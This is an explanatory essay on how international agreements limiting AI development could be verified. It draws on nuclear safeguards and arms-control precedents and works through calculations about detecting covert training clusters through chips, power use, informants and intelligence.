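People who propose "an IAEA for AI" sometimes have in mind a treaty between the United States and China, which is a different kind of arrangement from the IAEA's. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programs from the verification of arms control treaties.

| | IAEA safeguards | Arms control treaty |
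|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect in time if a country diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons | Check that the parties keep to agreed limits on weapons or tests |
| Who judges compliance | The international agency | The parties to the treaty |
| Kind of access | Regular inspections under standard agreements | Whatever the parties negotiate, from intrusive inspections to remote sensors |
| Possible AI equivalent | Checking how declared data centers use their chips | A US–Chinese agreement to limit or disclose large training runs |

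The IAEA can define its task quite precisely. It treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity" and aims to detect the diversion of that much within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. An AI agency would need a similar definition, and a limit in FLOP is the obvious candidate. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, that limit would have to be revised regularly as training methods improved.

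Treaties between rivals can give inspectors a surprising amount of access. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, American inspectors worked outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah.

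A permanent inspection post at a chip factory would be the closest equivalent to one at a missile factory, but AI chips are small enough to fit in a coat pocket, unlike missiles, which are many meters long. Inspectors at the gate would have to open every package, so they would probably need to count the chips inside the factory. The factory's owner would be much less willing to allow that, because its manufacturing methods are among its most valuable secrets.

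Panda and McKeon think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has. They also warn against planning for the worst case. No existing method could prove that nobody had hidden a single cluster, so governments that demanded such proof might reject an agreement that would catch most serious violations.

### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains more generally why governments refuse inspections. To reassure a rival, a state must reveal enough to show that it isn't cheating. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it is complying.

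They express this as a game in which one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. In each period, the first state compares what it could gain by arming with what it would lose if caught. Leaving out a factor that discounts future payoffs, it will comply only if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

- **λ** is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period.
- **τ** is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.
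- **S** is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for complying.
- **G** is what the first state gains if it succeeds in arming.
- **k** is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, the monitor must detect at least 11% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance is 20%, the monitor must detect at least 38%. The monitor must therefore detect far more when progress is rapid, which is a problem for an agreement about training runs that last only a few months.

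The model may be too optimistic for AI because it assumes that everyone learns immediately when the first state succeeds in arming. A state could finish a powerful AI system and keep it secret. It would then keep receiving the reward, and the monitor would need to detect more of its attempts.

The other requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or start an arms race of its own, than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if:

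minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ maximum monitoring that is safe to accept

Coe and Vaynman show that two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each was complying. They also distinguish monitoring that needs the other state's permission from monitoring that doesn't. Satellite images and chip sales records from foreign suppliers can mostly be collected without permission. Better physical evidence could therefore make an AI agreement easier to reach by reducing how much each state has to open its data centers to inspectors.

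Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, because its leaders believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow them. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that the programs were continuing, but they based this judgment almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its programs so well before that the lack of direct evidence didn't reassure them. A state caught hiding one AI cluster might also struggle to prove that it had no others.

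Naval agreements between the world wars also fit the argument. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit land and air forces, which would have required inspections. These cases support the theory but don't show how often the need for inspections determines whether states reach an agreement. States may also refuse arms control because they expect to win the arms race.

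Daley applies the theory to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, operators would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint technical body would compare those records with chip inventories. The agreement would aim to give each country warning of the other's new capabilities and would not cap development.

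Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Detailed records may reveal how a company trains its models, but removing details to protect those secrets makes the parties less certain about compliance. Better AI analysis can extract more from the remaining data, but this exposes secrets as well as violations. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

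Lawfare has published a more optimistic argument that the two countries could use cryptography to check each other's compliance without showing each other their models. Cryptographic techniques can let one party prove the result of a calculation without revealing the data behind it. This could ease the problem considerably at declared data centers, but nobody would run the required software in a hidden cluster.

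Daley also assumes that both governments want to be warned. If one expects a small lead to become permanent, it has little reason to reveal how far ahead it is, and no monitoring technology would change that.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses on AI development that uses thousands of chips, where the comparison with nuclear plants is most useful. Even at that scale, AI is easier to monitor than nuclear plants in some ways and harder in others.

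| Feature | Uranium enrichment | Large AI training runs | Which is easier to monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the key machines | Several countries have built their own centrifuges | TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips | AI |
| Heat per square meter | About 160 watts in a centrifuge plant | About 13,000 watts with H100s | AI |
| Physical residue | Uranium particles that can remain on surfaces | None | Enrichment |
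| Civilian use | A small number of plants serving nuclear reactors | Data centers serving most industries | Enrichment |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium for a bomb | Falls as training methods improve | Enrichment |
| Time needed | About a year with 1,000 centrifuges | Often a few months | Enrichment |

The concentration of chipmaking is the biggest advantage that monitoring AI has over monitoring nuclear technology. Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working for a European company and used them to build a plant in Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran and Libya. Someone who stole the design of an Nvidia chip would still need one of the world's few advanced chip factories to make it. Kemp argues that controls on the supply of nuclear technology are losing their value because even developing countries can now make basic centrifuges. Advanced AI chips haven't become that easy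 to make, although China now makes some of its own.

Inspectors looking for covert AI training are at a serious disadvantage because training leaves no residue. After the discovery of Natanz, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of Iran's equipment had come from abroad. Such traces can remain after the owner removes the machines. If a developer erases the logs and moves the chips out of a building, swabbing the building cannot show that anyone trained a model there.

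The institutions would also have to adapt faster than the IAEA, which took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol. If AI efficiency kept improving for that long, even at the slower of the two rates estimated earlier, inspectors using rules written for a 39 MW cluster could be looking for one that drew about 0.1 MW. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to change its thresholds without a new treaty each time.

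## How much confidence could all the signals give together?

Seven inspections a year would be of little use to a monitor with 500 suspicious buildings to visit. The number of suspicious buildings depends on how accurate the evidence is and how rare hidden clusters are.

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites that could hold an AI cluster, and five of them do. A test, such as a search for unusually steady power use, catches 90% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. These rates are invented, and they probably overstate how well a test would work against a builder who is trying to hide. The test will flag four or five of the real clusters along with about 500 innocent sites, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sites will have a cluster.

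The monitor can then apply a second test to the flagged sites, and a third to those still flagged. If the tests are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the list shrinks quickly. The table gives averages, so some cluster counts are fractions.

| Tests that flagged the site | Hidden clusters on the list | Innocent sites on the list | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
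| None yet | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| One | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Two | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |
| Three | 3.6 | 1.2 | 74% |

Each flag multiplies the odds that a site is guilty by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%:

odds after *n* flags = odds at the start × 18ⁿ

The odds that a given site has a real cluster start at about 1 to 2,000. One flag leaves them very low, and three raise them to about 3 to 1. But if a monitor requires all three flags, a cluster escapes whenever any one test misses it, and there is a 79% chance that at least one of the five will escape this way. If the monitor instead investigated every site flagged by any of the three tests, it would miss a given cluster only 0.1% of the time, but it would have about 1,430 sites to investigate.

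Shortening the list of candidates helps about as much as adding a test. If the list had 500 sites instead of 10,000 and still contained the five clusters, 15% of flagged sites would be real clusters after one test and 77% after two. But if the country had no hidden clusters, all three tests would still flag an average of one innocent site in 10,000, so three matching flags are a good reason to visit a building but weak grounds for accusing its owner.

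### One cover story can defeat several tests

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the tests make their mistakes independently. Steady power use, large coolers and rows of backup generators are all normal for a data center, so all three tests could flag an ordinary cloud data center. Suppose the same 100 ordinary data centers are among the 500 innocent sites that each test flags. After three tests, about 101 innocent sites would remain on the list with the 3.6 hidden clusters. Only 3.5% of the flagged sites would then be hidden clusters, compared with 74% if the mistakes were independent.

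Tests can also miss the same cluster for the same reason. If a state puts its chips in an old aluminum smelter, it may need no interconnection request, no earthworks and no new roof. If three tests each miss 10% of clusters independently, all three will miss about 1 cluster in 1,000. If they miss clusters for the same reason, such as reuse of an old smelter, all three could miss 1 in 10.

A monitor therefore gains more from evidence about a different part of the project than from more evidence about the building. The smelter explains the electricity use, but not why 16,000 chips are missing from the sales records. A front company abroad might explain the chips, since a single false end-user statement can deceive the seller, the customs office and the export authority, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from talking. To be safe, the hider needs consistent cover stories for the building and the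 chips, as well as the staff's silence.

### What an empty search is worth

Governments would also want to know how far to trust a search that finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its treaty partner has a covert cluster, and its search would find such a cluster 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

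A second independent search that also finds nothing would lower the chance from 7% to about 2%. If the second search can only find what the first would have found, the chance stays at 7%, however much the search costs.

The result also depends on the government's starting suspicion. A government that began with 60% suspicion would still be at 31% after the first search found nothing. Two governments could therefore look at the same satellite images and chip records and reasonably disagree about whether to keep a treaty.

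### The risk of using many sites

Distributed training lets a hider use small sites that are hard to find, but each additional site is another chance of exposure. If 20 sites each have an independent 5% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The figure is sensitive to both the risk at each site and the time.

| Yearly risk at each site | 20 sites for 90 days | 20 sites for one year | 20 sites for two years |
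|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

Whether dispersal helps the hider depends on how much safer the small sites are. If one large site had a 50% chance of exposure in a year, 20 small ones would be the better choice only if each had a risk below about 3.4%. A risk that low seems quite possible for a 6 MW site in an ordinary commercial building.

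The sites' risks probably aren't independent either. One purchasing office may supply all of them, so a single leaked spreadsheet could expose the whole network. The chance that no site is found is therefore higher than the table suggests, but if one is found, the hider may lose all 20. If the sites share no suppliers or staff, though, a monitor who finds one may learn little about where the others are.

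### Chips or buildings?

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should focus on. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for data centers.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a monitor could reliably detect the sites that matter, since a distributed training run could use clusters of only about 6 MW. Liquid cooling might reveal the newest chips, but they expect that a state could disguise it, and some powerful chips work with air cooling.

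They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work. A rule that made countries declare every data center above 5 MW would therefore cover mostly irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway, so it might be easier to follow the chips from the start.

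They also argue that the chip supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants are necessary for making AI chips, while there are hundreds or thousands of medium-sized data centers. In a related argument, the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls computing hardware one of the most promising things to verify because advanced AI requires it.

The case for buildings as a signal, which Wasil and colleagues take more seriously, is strongest for the largest runs. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the Electric Power Research Institute projects that a single training run could need 4 to 14 GW by 2030. No old smelter can supply that much power, and a run split across 20 sites would still need 200 to 700 MW at each. Chip records can miss smuggled chips, and Epoch AI reports that smugglers have already moved the equivalent of hundreds of thousands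 of H100s into China.

Specifying the size of the forbidden run resolves much of the disagreement. The table assumes a 90-day run on H100s in 8-bit format at 40% utilization. The last column uses the estimated world stock of 22 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Size of run | Chips | Power for the facility | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 0.3 MW | 0.0007% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 31 MW | 0.07% |
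| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 310 MW | 0.7% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.6 million | 3.1 GW | 7% |

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be hard to hide, whether a monitor searched for the building or counted chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could plausibly take place in an undisclosed building, and chip records would have to be extremely complete to reveal it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is too small to detect through satellites, grid data or a global count of chips, so a monitor would have to control nearly every small group of chips or hear about the run from someone involved.

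Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and construction, though they say that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the hider is a company. A shortfall in the chip records suggests that a hidden cluster exists somewhere, and a search of buildings might show where. If auditors found 50,000 chips missing in one country, that country's unexplained substations would deserve much more attention.

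### Informants, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to six stronger layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips or their network. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. They designed the layers to be largely independent, and think that any one of them could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented.

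If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch it 98% of the time. The three human layers, which are a whistleblower program, interviews and foreign spying, are the ones governments could use now, and together they would catch it 88% of the time. But a state could weaken all three at once by frightening its engineers into silence, which would also make them harder for foreign spies to recruit. If this cut each layer's chance to 20%, the three together would catch the violation about half the time.

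The chance that someone exposes a covert project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing the project in a year, a team as large as GPT-4's 287 named contributors would have a 25% chance of exposure, and one as large as Gemini's 1,254 would have a 71% chance. If the state reduced each person's chance to 0.01%, the larger team's chance would fall to 12%. Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely vary between a cleaner who never sees the servers and a researcher who opposes the project.

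Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, partly because they can test many kinds of claims, from how a company trained a model to how many chips a factory made. The nuclear record somewhat supports this, since a tip from an opposition group exposed Natanz. But several tips about Iraq were incomplete, and inspectors still had to investigate in person.

If AI systems replace some of these potential informants, they could be trained to refuse to help violate international agreements, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It also works only if the covert project uses a model with this training, and a state could steal or build one without it.

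Intelligence agencies appear to have connected a model to particular hardware at least once. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has asserted that a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Satellite images can't provide this kind of link. However, the model was already finished, and Moonshot was renting the chips commercially, so its cloud provider and suppliers had records.

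### How large could a covert project be?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040, contains the most developed forecast of a covert project. It estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, assuming that the United States carries out the plan's tracking policies competently. The range is an 80% interval, so the planners think there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the planners, gives the median as roughly 0.5%. The covert project counts as successful if the United States lacks "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials could still be very suspicious.

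The planners then model how fast such a project could advance. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research and development. The covert project has about 500,000, half of what the 0.5% median would imply. The open projects have 200 times as much compute, so the covert project advances slowly unless it can copy their discoveries.

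Copying would be easy under Plan A, because the plan would make AI companies publish their training methods so that outside researchers could check them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress would leak, assuming that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the compute that goes into training:

leaked progress = 0.5 × share of algorithms and data leaked + 0.5 × share of model weights stolen

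If 67% of the algorithms and data and 10% of the weights leaked, the covert project would get about 38% of the open projects' progress. (The post labels the 67% as the share "defended", but its total is correct only if 67% is the share that leaks.) The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of more secrecy.

| Rule on research | Progress that leaks | Safety information available to the public |
|---|---|---|
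| Nearly all training code and algorithms are public | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

These numbers are personal judgments, but they show why the plan relies on compute for most of its AI progress, because a covert project can read a published algorithm but needs physical hardware to run a data center.

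The 0.1% to 1.4% range describes how much China could divert before the deal, and excludes the chance that the project is discovered afterward. The planners think a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered even without new technology. They are more confident that no covert project would remain by 2040, when the scenario includes reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing their secrets. That extra confidence depends on future inventions, since neither technology exists in that form today.

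*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that, even with later detection, there is around a 20% risk of a covert project overtaking the deal or getting close enough to force the other side to act. A colleague of the author puts the chance of the deal itself breaking down or degrading within ten years at about 50%. On these figures, better monitoring would address the smaller risk, although fear of hidden projects could itself cause a breakdown.

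The forecast also shows that verification gets harder as the world's stock of chips grows. To rule out a hidden cluster of 16,000 H100e at the end of 2025, a monitor would have had to account for 99.93% of the world's compute. If the stock were 200 million H100e, the monitor would have to account for 99.992%. The same percentage error therefore leaves room for a larger secret project each year.

### Disputes over the forecast

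One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan called the fear of covert projects exaggerated. In a world that had already agreed to dismantle its advanced chip factories, the commenter thought espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project, and expected other countries to bomb it. The commenter also argued that most hidden chips would break within about five years, and that a project would become visible if it turned its AI into robots or drone armies. The commenter doubted that either government would try, since both would be afraid of what they might create.

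Another participant replied that each country could still gain an advantage by building a system slightly more powerful than the treaty allowed, however cautious the treaty was. That seems right, and governments have often broken agreements they had good reasons to keep. The point about robots is stronger, but it concerns what a project does with a finished system, when it would be too late to prevent the training.

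Critics also disagree about whether the plan controls the right thing. Some would rather restrict chips than algorithms, because governments can count and destroy physical machines. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs might matter more under chip restrictions, since it would have few open competitors. Others worry that someone will publish an algorithm so efficient that a project with far less than 0.1% of world compute could be a serious threat.

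Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) raises a different problem. Plan A would let the world keep building data centers but limit how they are used. By the 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough compute for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. According to Forethought, a single project that secretly started one could have superintelligence within a week.

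Physical evidence would hardly help against that. The chips could be in a declared building with its normal power supply, so no record would show anything missing. Even a hidden network of 20 sites, each with a 5% yearly risk of exposure, would have only about a 2% chance of being exposed in any given week. Supply-chain data can't establish whether a week is realistic, since that is a question about AI research. To have any chance, a monitor would need continuous checks inside the data center.

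The civil liberties objection is that chip tracking would create an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten answers that the tracking is meant to let China and America make a deal without trusting each other, and that it applies to AI chips. This answer is convincing for clusters of thousands of chips, which few organizations own, but becomes less so as the threshold for tracking falls toward the number a university laboratory might buy.

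### A draft treaty and a plan for preparing one

Two proposals show how much the monitor's task depends on the limit it enforces. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. In 2026, the Institute for Progress published 23 recommendations to prepare for a possible slowdown without deciding on one now. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had earlier asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research.

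| | Scher and colleagues | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research, still to be set |
| Chips | No more than 16 H100e together outside monitored facilities | A registry based on US chip sales, and location checks for exported chips |
| Finding hidden sites | Supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, intelligence, power monitoring, challenge inspections | Intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, chip accounting |
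| Access to data centers | Continuing physical access for inspectors at first, with less as chip security improves | A pilot data center to show that verification works at a reasonable cost |
| People | Interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs | Legal protection for whistleblowers |

Scher and colleagues' training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low by current standards. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with that much compute again. At 40% utilization in 8-bit format, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip limit fits the ban quite well. But the same chips could reach 10²² FLOP in nine days, so runs that require approval could take place outside monitored facilities, and the monitor would depend on people to report them.

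The treaty would also need an almost complete inventory of existing chips. If monitors failed to locate just 0.1% of the world's stock as of the end of 2025, someone could bring those 22,000 H100e together and perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 hours. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total. They reject voluntary registration because each government would assume that the other was holding chips back. They also reject relying on remote checks alone because an owner could decline to update a chip's software.

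Better algorithms would gradually undermine a fixed limit on training compute. The Institute for Progress suggests that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, compared with the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use. At a tenfold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on better training methods as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview and watch. Physical evidence would do little to help enforce these restrictions, because a researcher can develop an idea without a large cluster.

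The Institute for Progress asks for much less access. It wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and what they use it for, much as they track nuclear material to support the IAEA. It argues that checks at declared data centers are of little use if a country has others that nobody knows about. It also expects that governments might want a deal before better verification technology is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do most of the verification.

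This approach has a large advantage in that it can begin without a treaty. But the Institute hasn't proposed specific thresholds, and its illustrative examples include how fast models improve and whether an AI system has found a practical way to break common encryption. No satellite or customs record would show either of these, so intelligence agencies could locate a competitor's chips and still not know whether its research had crossed such a threshold.

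The Institute for Progress also proposes a contest that could replace some of the guesswork about detection rates. Teams from governments and AI companies would each receive a small cluster, generally below 1 MW, and agree on mock limits for its use. Teams would win prizes for breaking the limits without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The results would be much better evidence than an invented 90% success rate, because the cheaters would be skilled and motivated. But the organizers would know where every cluster was, so the contest wouldn't test whether anyone could find a hidden building.
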